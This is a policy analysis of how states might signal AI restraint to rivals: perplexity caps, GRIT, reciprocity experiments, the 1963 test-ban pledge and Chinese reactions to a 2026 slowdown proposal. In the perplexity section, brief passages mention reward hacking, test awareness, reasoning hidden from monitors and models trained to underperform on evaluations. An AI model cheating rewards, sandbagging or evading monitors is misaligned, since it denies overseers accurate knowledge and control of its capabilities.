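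As with compute, the limit has to bind. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. A ban on models with a loss below 0.70 would not restrict OpenAI today. Setting the limit at 0.74 would keep it from using the November model, but it could reverse that restraint in a day by switching the model on. The right level would also be difficult to choose. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

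Kaplan welcomed the disclosure but raised three objections to using perplexity as a limit. First, perplexity measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives figures for four OpenAI models. The right-hand column is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
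| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, the sender would lose at most about half a month of lead for each month it kept a perplexity cap. To lose the required four months of lead, the example state would have to keep the cap for more than eight months, or for up to 16 months at the upper end of Ivanov's range.

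Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their scores look worse. They could change how a training run ends, or add other goals to it, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. They would lose nothing, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. This is a serious weakness in a signal, because a greedy state could appear to hold back without giving up any capability.

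The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through similar training after pretraining. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that stronger pretraining made alignment easier. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to notice it was being tested. OpenAI worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning where monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that risk but thinks the risk from heavier reinforcement learning is greater.

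Companies' scores are also hard to compare because each company uses its own test material. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic test on private code. Anthropic's best public model has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's model is far ahead. A shared test would help. Developers often spoil shared tests by training on the answers, but under a cap that would only bring them closer to the limit. They might instead remove similar material from training to make their scores worse.

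Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add other measures, including tests of finished models and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index in the table uses a method from Ho and colleagues, who give each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and fit both to the scores of 179 models on 38 tests. A model's expected score on a test is 50 percent when *C* equals *D*, and rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* grows. This puts models on one scale even if they have no tests in common.

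The index includes gains from reinforcement learning, but it depends on tests that are hard enough, and these are running short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Kaplan also argues that a company could lower its index score only by selling a worse product or by lying, which auditors might discover. That argument is weaker for a government laboratory, which has no customers and could train a model to do badly on tests while keeping a better version for itself. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's essay nor one that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published on November 30 includes outside checks. Kaplan would rely on embedded evaluators, who could catch a company hiding a better model only if they could see every model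 it had. A rival government would need the same assurance about a state's secret projects.

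## Starting with small steps and raising the stakes

A government that adopts a large pause or cap has to guess what its rival wants before seeing how the rival responds. It could instead take a small step, watch the response and then decide whether to give up more. Small, reversible steps are also easier to get approved at home.

### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a sender thinks there is an even chance that its rival is benign. The sender gains 4 points in each period when both hold back and loses 6 in each period when it holds back alone. If it had to commit to holding back for two periods, it would gain 8 points against a benign rival and lose 12 against a greedy one. That is an average loss of 2 points, so it should refuse.

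Now suppose the sender can stop after the first period, and the rival's behavior by then has revealed its type. The sender still gains 8 points against a benign rival but loses only 6 against a greedy one. The option to stop therefore raises the average result by 3 points, from a loss of 2 to a gain of 1. Restarting may also lose the sender some points, for example if it has to rehire staff. Since the sender would restart only against a greedy rival, which is half the time, the average stays positive as long as restarting loses it less than 2 points.

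The sender also has to notice in time that a rival is racing. If a greedy rival can race secretly through both periods, the sender loses the full 12 points, just as it would without the option.

The history of arms control shows the political advantage most clearly. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, studied steps that the United States and the Soviet Union took without any written obligation. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while legislatures usually had little say over these informal steps except through the budget. Even so, leaders used them less freely than one would expect from the arithmetic above. Bunn and Holloway cite research showing that officials hesitate to move first when they are unsure how the rival will respond, especially if they need quick results.

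### Osgood's procedure

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a method for starting such exchanges, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. He thought the superpowers were stuck in a waiting game, with each doing nothing while it tried to make the other concede. He wanted one of them to begin "an arms race in reverse". Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted six of his rules, which together with his later revisions give roughly this procedure:

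1. Announce a step publicly before taking it, and explain that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
2. Carry it out as announced.
3. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Continue with further modest steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at first.
5. Keep the means to retaliate, and use them if the rival exploits a step.
6. Take riskier steps only as the rival reciprocates.

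Osgood also advised varying the steps, so that an arms measure might follow a scientific or economic one. The nonproliferation scholar Sarah Bidgood notes that his 1980 version put much more emphasis on protecting the state that goes first.

Bunn and Holloway compare GRIT with two other strategies. Tit-for-tat, which comes from game theory, begins with a cooperative act and then copies whatever the rival does. In conditional reciprocity, a state offers to act if the rival does something specific in return.

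| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sender ask for a reply? | Yes, openly | Only by implication | Yes, as a requirement |
| Who chooses the reply? | The rival | The rival | The sender |
| What if the rival does nothing? | The sender takes more steps | The sender waits | The sender pulls back |
| What if the rival exploits the step? | The sender probably retaliates | The sender retaliates | The sender pulls back or retaliates |

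In Bunn and Holloway's reading of the Cold War, conditional reciprocity was the most effective way to get a response. They also cite statistical studies in which GRIT worked much better than tit-for-tat. A single gesture with no request attached seems to have been too little to overcome the other side's bureaucratic inertia.

### GRIT in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) turned GRIT into a program to play against people. The program stated its intentions in general terms, announced specific choices and sometimes retaliated when a player exploited it. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against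 this program or one of three others, including a tit-for-tat program and a competitive one that made deceitful announcements.

Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, later tested whether GRIT works on people inclined to compete. They sorted 87 participants into cooperators and competitors. For the first ten rounds, everyone faced a simulated player that cooperated half the time. For the next ten, that player used GRIT, used tit-for-tat or always cooperated. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. Constant cooperation failed even with the cooperators, which counts against the idea that a state can win over a rival through unconditional generosity.

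Small steps may also help when several parties have to contribute. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) let players add gradually to a fund that benefited the whole group, so nobody had to give much more than the others before seeing what they would do. The first of two experiments suggested that letting players commit gradually can increase contributions.

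The laboratory results support announcing a policy and backing it with the threat of retaliation. But a participant cheated in the twelfth round had 18 more rounds to recover, while a state that gives up its lead in AI at the wrong moment may have no later chance to recover.

### Why a patient cheat waits

Economists have studied how fast the stakes should rise. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) modeled two partners who do not know each other's type. They set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) found that in the most efficient arrangements, the partners generally start small and then raise the stakes. Good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start.

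That speed depends on the partners sticking to their plan. Starting small passed the 1999 model's strict test of whether an arrangement would survive renegotiation, but the types separated more slowly. Governments can always renegotiate, so they should probably expect the slower result.

Small stakes can expose a cheat if it is impatient. Suppose betraying its partner would gain a cheat 1 point this year or 2 points next year. An impatient cheat that values next year's gains at 40 percent of this year's treats the 2 points as worth 0.8, so it betrays its partner now. A patient cheat that values them at 90 percent treats the 2 points as worth 1.8, so it keeps cooperating this year. It would betray its partner now only if next year's stakes were less than about 11 percent higher than this year's.

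A greedy state might be impatient because its leader is about to leave office or because a third country is catching up. If it is patient, the stakes have to rise slowly to expose it. *Starting Small*, which reports an experiment with a two-round prisoner's dilemma, similarly recommends making the stakes larger in the second round than in the first, "but not too much larger".

AI may not allow the stakes to rise so gradually. If the last step is a decision not to build superintelligence, and cheating on it would be worth 50 times as much as cheating on the step before, nearly every greedy state would wait to cheat until then. Only a state that valued the next stage's gains at less than 2 percent of present ones would reveal itself by cheating earlier. The two states would need about 38 steps to raise the stakes 50-fold in increases of less than 11 percent, and AI progress may not come in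 such small increments.

Bidgood cites a related objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state that was trustworthy on small matters will remain so when the stakes and the temptation are higher. A long record of kept promises is good evidence that a state is not an impatient cheat. But that record should count for less as AI comes closer to offering a decisive strategic advantage, because a patient cheat would be waiting for that advantage.

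### When reciprocity hides a rival's type

Before a government takes a larger step, it has to judge what it can learn from the rival's replies, which depends partly on its own policy. If the government promises to match every act of restraint and punish every breach, even a greedy rival has reason to hold back, since it gets nothing otherwise.

Haynes and Yoder analyze this problem in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024). In their model, a highly reciprocal policy gets hostile states to cooperate in the short term, but this makes cooperation a less credible sign of good intentions. A less reciprocal policy makes cooperation better evidence, but the government loses some cooperation it could have had from hostile states. Lindskold's 1983 experiment fits this pattern, because GRIT drew cooperation from competitors as well as cooperators, so a participant's cooperation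 did little to show which type they were.

In the earlier two-period example, the sender does better by getting cooperation than by getting information. When the rival's behavior in the first period revealed its type, the sender gained an average of 1 point. If the promise of reciprocity instead persuades every greedy rival to hold back in the first period, the sender gains 4 points in that period whatever the rival's type, but learns nothing. Since it would lose a point on average in a second period, it should stop after the first and keep its 4 points.

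The answer changes if the second period is ten times as important. A sender that has learned the rival's type can safely continue with a benign one, and averages 19 points. A sender that has learned nothing must still stop, with 4 points. With these payoffs, information becomes more valuable than early cooperation once the second period matters more than 2.5 times as much as the first. Anyone who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would put the ratio far higher, and so should be wary of securing early cooperation in a way that reveals nothing about the rival. One remedy is to hold back for a fixed time whatever the rival does. A greedy rival would then lose nothing by racing openly, and would be more likely to reveal its type.

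A rival that reciprocates also learns less about the sender's intent. If a state with a nine-month lead pauses for three months and its rival does the same, the lead is still nine months. The pause has put the sender in little danger, but a greedy sender would have been content with it too, because racing would have led its rival to race as well. Months of pausing that the rival doesn't match are better evidence of good intent. Osgood's advice to continue even when the rival doesn't reciprocate therefore makes GRIT both more informative and more dangerous than tit-for-tat.

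Under strict reciprocity, one misunderstood move can also start a series of retaliations. Van Lange (2002) argues for being a little more cooperative than one's partner was. A state with a comfortable lead could risk that on a small step, though probably not on the last one.

### Kennedy's suspension of atmospheric tests

The best-known example of a small reversible step that led to a treaty is John F. Kennedy's 1963 pledge on nuclear testing. The superpowers had tried something similar in 1958, when both stopped testing while they negotiated a complete ban. The pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, count a record 178 tests by the nuclear powers in 1962.

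In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes him as saying, "We will not be the first to resume." According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*, he called the declaration "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one. One American newspaper accused him of appeasement.

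The United States gave up very little at first under the pledge, and it kept its ability to resume atmospheric testing. Eight days after the pledge, White House officials agreed that preparations for atmospheric tests overseas could go on quietly. The State Department's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records their view that an airport program gave "an adequate cover story" for work at Johnston Island, in the Pacific. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, noted in his *Office Diary* (1963) that he attended a meeting on June 21 about which weapons to explode in a 1964 atmospheric series.

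The Soviets nevertheless responded quickly. The government broadcast a translation of the whole speech and let the press reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. On July 2, Premier Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an idea he had previously rejected. Negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text by July 25, and the treaty took effect in October. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

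But much else was pushing the two governments in the same direction. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes public alarm over radioactive fallout, the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and a shared worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had agreed to high-level talks before Kennedy spoke. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the July talks, Harriman came to think that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China, whose leaders were quarreling with Moscow and would refuse to sign.

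The treaty's narrower scope also mattered. Earlier talks had failed over inspections, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. A ban that allowed underground tests did not need inspectors, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside. Allowing underground tests also made the treaty a smaller sacrifice. According to Kimball and Boese, Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

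Burr and Montford credit the speech and secret messages between the leaders with breaking the ice. That is plausible, since Khrushchev dropped his objection to a limited ban only three weeks later. But a greedy United States could easily have made the same pledge, so it was weak evidence of American intentions. The speech probably helped more by inviting a reply when both governments wanted a deal and could see whether the other was keeping to it. A halt in AI training is much harder to see from abroad.

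Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. Bidgood found that Kennedy's papers include a copy of Osgood's book that someone had sent him, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said he had not heard of GRIT at the time. Bunn and Holloway classify the pledge as conditional reciprocity because it would lapse if the Soviet Union tested.

Further steps followed, including cuts in planned production of nuclear material and the withdrawal of about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from the two Germanies. Bunn and Holloway attribute the end of this cooperation partly to Khrushchev's fall in October 1964 and partly to the escalation of the war in Vietnam. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, saw trouble as early as the autumn of 1963. The Soviet Union had begun making its own offers, and Washington feared losing control of a process in which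 it had to answer each one.

### A ladder of AI steps

Some scholars have proposed similar exchanges for the United States and China. Sinica Podcast's *Rebuilding Trust in a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Lyle Goldstein's "cooperation spirals", in which each explicit step invites a reply and requires more trust than the last. For AI, a natural place to begin is developers' release schedules for new models.

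*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a minimum gap between one developer's frontier releases. The gap would grow by perhaps two weeks after each release until it reached 12 or 24 weeks, and everyone could shorten it if a competitor defected. A developer that used to release a model every six weeks would wait eight weeks, then ten, then twelve. After three releases, it would be 12 weeks behind its old schedule.

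Delaying releases is an easy first step because outsiders can check release dates without inspectors. It is also a weak signal, because developers can keep training stronger models while the public waits. The post argues that Chinese companies might accept a delay because a few weeks are a small part of the gap they already have to close. If so, their acceptance would also be a weak signal.

The table puts this step at the bottom of a hypothetical ladder for the example state used earlier, which has a nine-month lead and can safely lose six months of it. The government imposes each step on all its developers. The exposure column assumes that the rival races throughout and that the developers return to their usual pace between steps.

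| Step | Cost to the sender | Exposure: lead lost in this step (and in total) | Review date | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lengthen the gap between releases by two weeks each time | Delayed sales | Almost none (0 months) | After three months | The rival has not exploited the delay |
| 2. Halt the largest training runs for a month while other work keeps half the usual pace | Later models, perhaps some idle chips | 0.5 months (0.5) | At the end of the month | The same; a reply is welcome but not required |
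| 3. Halt all work on stronger models for two months | Two months of progress | 2 months (2.5) | After each month | The rival has taken a visible step that costs it something |
| 4. Repeat the full halt for two and a half months | Two and a half months of progress | 2.5 months (5) | Every two weeks | The rival has matched the halt and let the sender check |
| 5. Accept a joint cap on each country's compute | Much of the planned growth in AI | As many months as the rival can cheat unnoticed | Every three months | Last step; continue only while inspections work |

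If the rival never responds, the sender stops after the third step with 6.5 months of lead. If the rival makes one small concession and then races throughout the fourth step, the sender still has a four-month lead, one month more than it needs. That spare month has to cover any delay in detecting the deception and returning to full speed. After such a loss, the sender can enter the fifth step only if inspectors would catch cheating within a month, compared with 3.5 months if the rival had fully matched the fourth step.

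The lower steps would do little to prove the sender's intentions. In the earlier pause example, the rival started with a 30 percent estimate that the sender was benign, and it should raise that to only 32 percent after the third step. Even if the rival had matched none of the restraint, its estimate after the fourth step would still be too low for it to hold back. The early steps are useful because they let the sender find out whether the rival will respond at all before the sender has given up much.

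A greedy rival that knew the whole plan could exploit it by making the smallest concession that qualified for the fourth step and then gaining two and a half months. Osgood wanted initiatives to be unpredictable until the sender announced them, which would make such exploitation harder. But a benign rival has to know what sort of reply will count, so the sender could publish the condition for the next step and keep the size and timing of later steps secret.

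Each halt should end on its review date unless the government renews it. Officials who have staked their reputations on the policy may see hopeful signs in an ambiguous reply and let a halt continue. If continuing it requires a new decision every few weeks, they at least have to say what the rival has done to justify the extension.

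## How a rival interprets a step

Each step in such a series depends on how the rival interpreted the previous one. The rival has to see the step, believe that it was costly and find no better explanation for it than good intent. A step of the right size can still fail if any of these conditions is not met.

Suppose a receiver initially sees a 30 percent chance that the sender is benign. Every benign state would take the step, and so would a tenth of greedy states. The table shows how two common suspicions weaken the evidence.

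| What the receiver suspects | Share of greedy states that would appear to take the step | New estimate that the sender is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Only the usual mimicry | 10 percent | 81 percent |
| Of the other greedy states, 30 percent could fake the step | 37 percent | 54 percent |
| Of the other greedy states, 70 percent would take it for reasons of their own | 73 percent | 37 percent |
| Both | 81 percent | 35 percent |

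Inspectors can remove the suspicion that a step was faked, but they can do little about the suspicion that a greedy state would have taken it anyway, which weakens the signal more in this example. A government could prove beyond doubt that it had halted its training runs and still raise its rival's confidence in it only from 30 to 37 percent.

### Kydd's model in the laboratory

To test how well people read such signals, Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University. The payoffs followed the pattern in the earlier table, with each point worth about 33 cents. In the second round, a benign player earned a dollar if both players cooperated and nothing for cooperating alone.

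Software paired the players at random and showed each player their type and the probability that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, the players saw what their partners had done, guessed their partners' types for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were. The researchers collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

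Behavior changed in the direction Kydd predicted. As the first-round stake rose, cooperation fell faster among hostile players than among benign ones, so it became better evidence that a player was benign. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stake and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Participants' trust accordingly rose more after a partner cooperated at a higher stake. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, where cooperation was both fairly common and fairly credible.

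But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. If players were perfectly rational, every benign pair would have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake. Averaged over the three levels of trust, real pairs cooperated most often at a stake of 0.6, where the rate was just over 40 percent. A pair cooperates only if both players do, so a rate of 40 percent would result if each player independently cooperated about 63 percent of the time.

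Trust also mattered more than Kydd had suggested. When the chance of a benign partner was two in three, the best rate was 54 percent. When it was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Yoder and Haynes trace much of the shortfall to excessive pessimism. Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round 43 percent of the time when cooperating was the better choice, even allowing for other players' mistakes. With high trust and a stake of 0.6, for example, cooperating earned an average of 91 cents and refusing earned 65. The players who refused also judged their partners less accurately. Their trust rose by 19 percentage points after a partner cooperated, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the cooperators.

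Students playing for a dollar may not behave as governments do. Yoder and Haynes argue that officials probably reason at least as carefully as the students, so the support for the direction of Kydd's predictions should carry over. By the same argument, officials might cooperate more often than the students did. But many participants were economics majors who seemed to understand the game, and practice did not change how they played. Yoder and Haynes therefore think the optimists now need to show that policymakers respond better.

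The receiver's job was also unusually easy in the laboratory. Players saw every move without error, knew exactly what it cost and how common benign partners were, and could not attribute a partner's cooperation to some unrelated reason. Governments have to guess at all of this. But a player who was cheated lost less than a dollar or two and met a new partner minutes later, so the game is weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could ruin them.

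The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of how often states would reassure each other. They are more useful as a warning that a step just large enough on paper will probably persuade fewer officials than it should. The example state, whose suitable range was four to six months of lead, would have reason to aim for the upper half, although that leaves less room for its own mistakes.

### Who is reading

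*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on how Americans interpreted costly signals in the context of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the signals polarized opinion.

A step can raise officials' average trust in the sender while widening the disagreement between them. Suppose one official gives the sender a 60 percent chance of being benign and another gives it 20 percent. The first thinks a benign state would be three times as likely as a greedy one to take the step, and raises the estimate to 82 percent. The second thinks it would be only 1.2 times as likely, and raises the estimate to 23 percent. Their average rises from 40 to about 52 percent, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 59. If the second official controls the decision, the sender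 has gained almost nothing. A sender should therefore find out which officials can block a response and choose a step that those officials think a greedy state would be unlikely to take.

For American signals about AI, those officials are in Beijing. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes political analysts there who read the same posts and papers as their American counterparts but search them for evidence of a coordinated plot against China. They use balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do. Zhang thinks this approach is reasonable but often misses sincere conviction. She recalls telling a well-traveled Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants export controls simply because he believes democracies should dominate a technology this powerful. The acquaintance found this explanation too simple to be plausible.

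Distrust has spread to Chinese engineers as well. In a personal blog post that went viral in September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also wrote that he saw no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he held back. A benign player behaves this way when its trust is too low, and an American analyst could easily mistake this behavior for greed.

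A failed attempt at reassurance may make matters worse if everybody sees it fail. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that meet in every generation, with only a faint and sometimes mistaken memory of the last encounter. A costly private message makes conflict less likely to begin but does not shorten a conflict already under way. Once there is even a small chance that messages leak, one public success may lead every later generation to expect peace, and one public failure may lead them all to expect conflict.

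Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that public pledges are better if the audience is ready to build on a single success, and that private channels are better otherwise. Governments remember far more than the groups in this model, so a failure is unlikely to be permanent. Still, the advice suits a sender whose rival has a hostile press. But a private promise does not bind the sender, since nobody else would know if the sender broke it.

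### How Beijing read the September slowdown

Amodei's plan to slow AI development reached a public that already had a low opinion of his company. In May, Anthropic had published a paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), China's official Science and Technology Daily called the paper ill-timed and complained that it left out dialogue and cooperation.

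Tensions were also high in the week of the essay. Castillo and Chan report that a few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry responded on September 9. According to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry said the charges proved that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". It threatened countermeasures but also said China was willing to hold constructive talks on AI.

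Three days later, Amodei published an essay calling for restraint, as well as tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator interviewed for the article, called it contradictory to say that pacing would need China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run Global Times went further, claiming that the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI development.

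Other Americans, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, were arguing against any slowdown. Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Several experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, treated Amodei's position and Johnson's as expressions of the same wish to contain China, though the disagreement might have suggested to Chinese readers that Amodei wanted something different from his government.

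A receiver that reasons in this way cannot learn from American behavior, because it believes a greedy United States would be equally likely to slow down or to press on. One of Qi's experts, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, did make a testable prediction. He said that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". He was wrong, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. But both companies continued other work, so a skeptic could admit that Ma was wrong and still keep most of their suspicion.

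Newspaper commentary may also be a poor guide to what Chinese leaders believe. A government that privately found a step encouraging might still dismiss it in public, hoping to get a larger one. The foreign ministry was less hostile than the Global Times, saying that all parties should work together on AI. Reuters' sources said at the time that the two governments still planned to discuss frontier AI safety that month.

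### How a hostile act cancels a signal

A receiver weighs everything the sender does, and an unfriendly act can outweigh a friendly one. The receiver that starts with a 30 percent estimate that the sender is benign might expect 30 percent of benign states and 90 percent of greedy ones to push for new chip controls. If the sender pushes for the controls but also takes a step that only 10 percent of greedy states would take, the estimate rises to 59 percent, rather than the 81 percent it would reach from the step alone. If half of greedy states would take the step, the estimate falls to 22 percent. The sender is then less trusted than before despite its sacrifice, although pushing for the controls without taking the step would have lowered the estimate further, to about 13 percent.

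This calculation treats the two acts as separate pieces of evidence. Chip controls can do more harm than it shows, because they also reduce what the sender gives up by slowing down. Suppose the example state, with its nine-month lead, halts all work for five months. If the rival keeps its usual pace, the lead shrinks to four months, which is a convincing sacrifice. Now suppose the state also imposes controls that slow the rival to 60 percent of its usual pace. During the halt, the rival makes only three months' worth of its usual progress, leaving six months' worth to cover. At the slower pace, that would take ten months, so the state's lead is a month longer than it was before the halt.

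A greedy state would gladly accept that combination. The state would have to halt for 11 months to cut the lead to four months despite the controls.

It matters whether the controls are new. If the state would have imposed them anyway, its lead would have grown to 15 months without the halt, so the halt still shortens the lead by the full five months. When judging an American slowdown, Beijing could therefore reasonably count only the restrictions that came with it, not those already in force. Amodei asked Washington both to keep its existing controls and to strengthen them, and presented the whole as one strategy, so Chinese readers had good reason to treat it as a package.

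Even so, a benign government might want the same package, because it may be willing to slow down only if its rival cannot use the time to get ahead. In an interview with CBS News, Amodei called the possibility of a rival doing so the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Chip controls make a longer halt safe by reducing the sender's exposure, but this removes much of the sacrifice that would have made the halt informative. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's view to Castillo and Chan. If the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

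A sender could reduce the conflict between the two policies by linking them, for instance by offering to relax particular controls as a concession once the rival accepts inspections. It could at least avoid announcing new controls in the same week as a halt.

### Restraint that serves the sender anyway

Chinese commentators also suspected a commercial motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei and now directs a robotics research group in Shenzhen, argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the future of nations.

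Some Americans said much the same. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, and People's Daily Online repeated the remark, along with skeptical passages from the BBC and The Atlantic. A foreign government therefore receives a signal along with what the sender's critics at home have said about it.

The communication scholar Dave Karpf makes a more careful version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He adds that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, because whether readers find it responsible or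 see more salesmanship depends on whether they already trust him.

Karpf also doubts the outside evaluators who are supposed to make a slowdown verifiable. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas Anthropic invites its evaluators in. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's own engineers do, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to dismiss the evaluators' reports could cite this argument.

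None of this shows that the motive was selfish, but any benefit to the sender weakens the evidence that it is benign, unless only a benign state would value that benefit. In the earlier example, a five-month halt should deter a greedy state, which could expect to gain only four months of lead from being believed. If that state also uses the halt to repair faulty models, and the repairs are worth two months to it, its net loss is only three months. That is less than the four months it could gain, so the halt no longer deters it.

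Self-interested restraint can still make both countries safer, because a receiver ultimately cares about what the sender will do. Under the milder payoffs, a benign state holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is benign and will hold back. It also thinks that 40 percent of greedy states would hold back for now because they fear losing control of their own systems. The total chance of restraint is then 58 percent (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), which is enough, even though the state's opinion of its rival's character has not improved.

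This would fall far short of the 90 percent that the harsher payoffs require. The receiver should also expect the restraint to be temporary, because a greedy state that slowed down out of fear of its own models would resume the race once it had fixed them, perhaps in a stronger position.

Chinese officials have similar fears. Castillo and Chan mention that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. American officials who want China to slow down may do better to provide convincing evidence of the danger than to insist on their own good intentions. Chinese researchers need to be able to check that evidence themselves, because they have learned to treat American warnings as marketing.

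### Telling whether a signal has worked

A sender has to judge the result mainly by what the rival does, because the rival may have reasons to hide what it thinks. These signs are suggestive at best:

- The rival has probably missed the step if its officials never mention it, or if they keep describing the sender's program as though nothing had changed. The sender should repeat the step in a form that the rival can observe.
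- If officials describe the step accurately but attribute it to profit, technical trouble or containment, they have discounted it. They may also point to some other policy that they find threatening, which tells the sender what to change. China's public response in September fits this description.
- Detailed questions about how to verify the step suggest that the rival is taking it seriously, though a greedy rival might ask them to learn about the sender's program.
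- The best sign of belief is a sacrifice that the rival could have avoided, such as delaying a large training run of its own before the sender has promised anything in return.

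## Acting alone or waiting for a verified agreement

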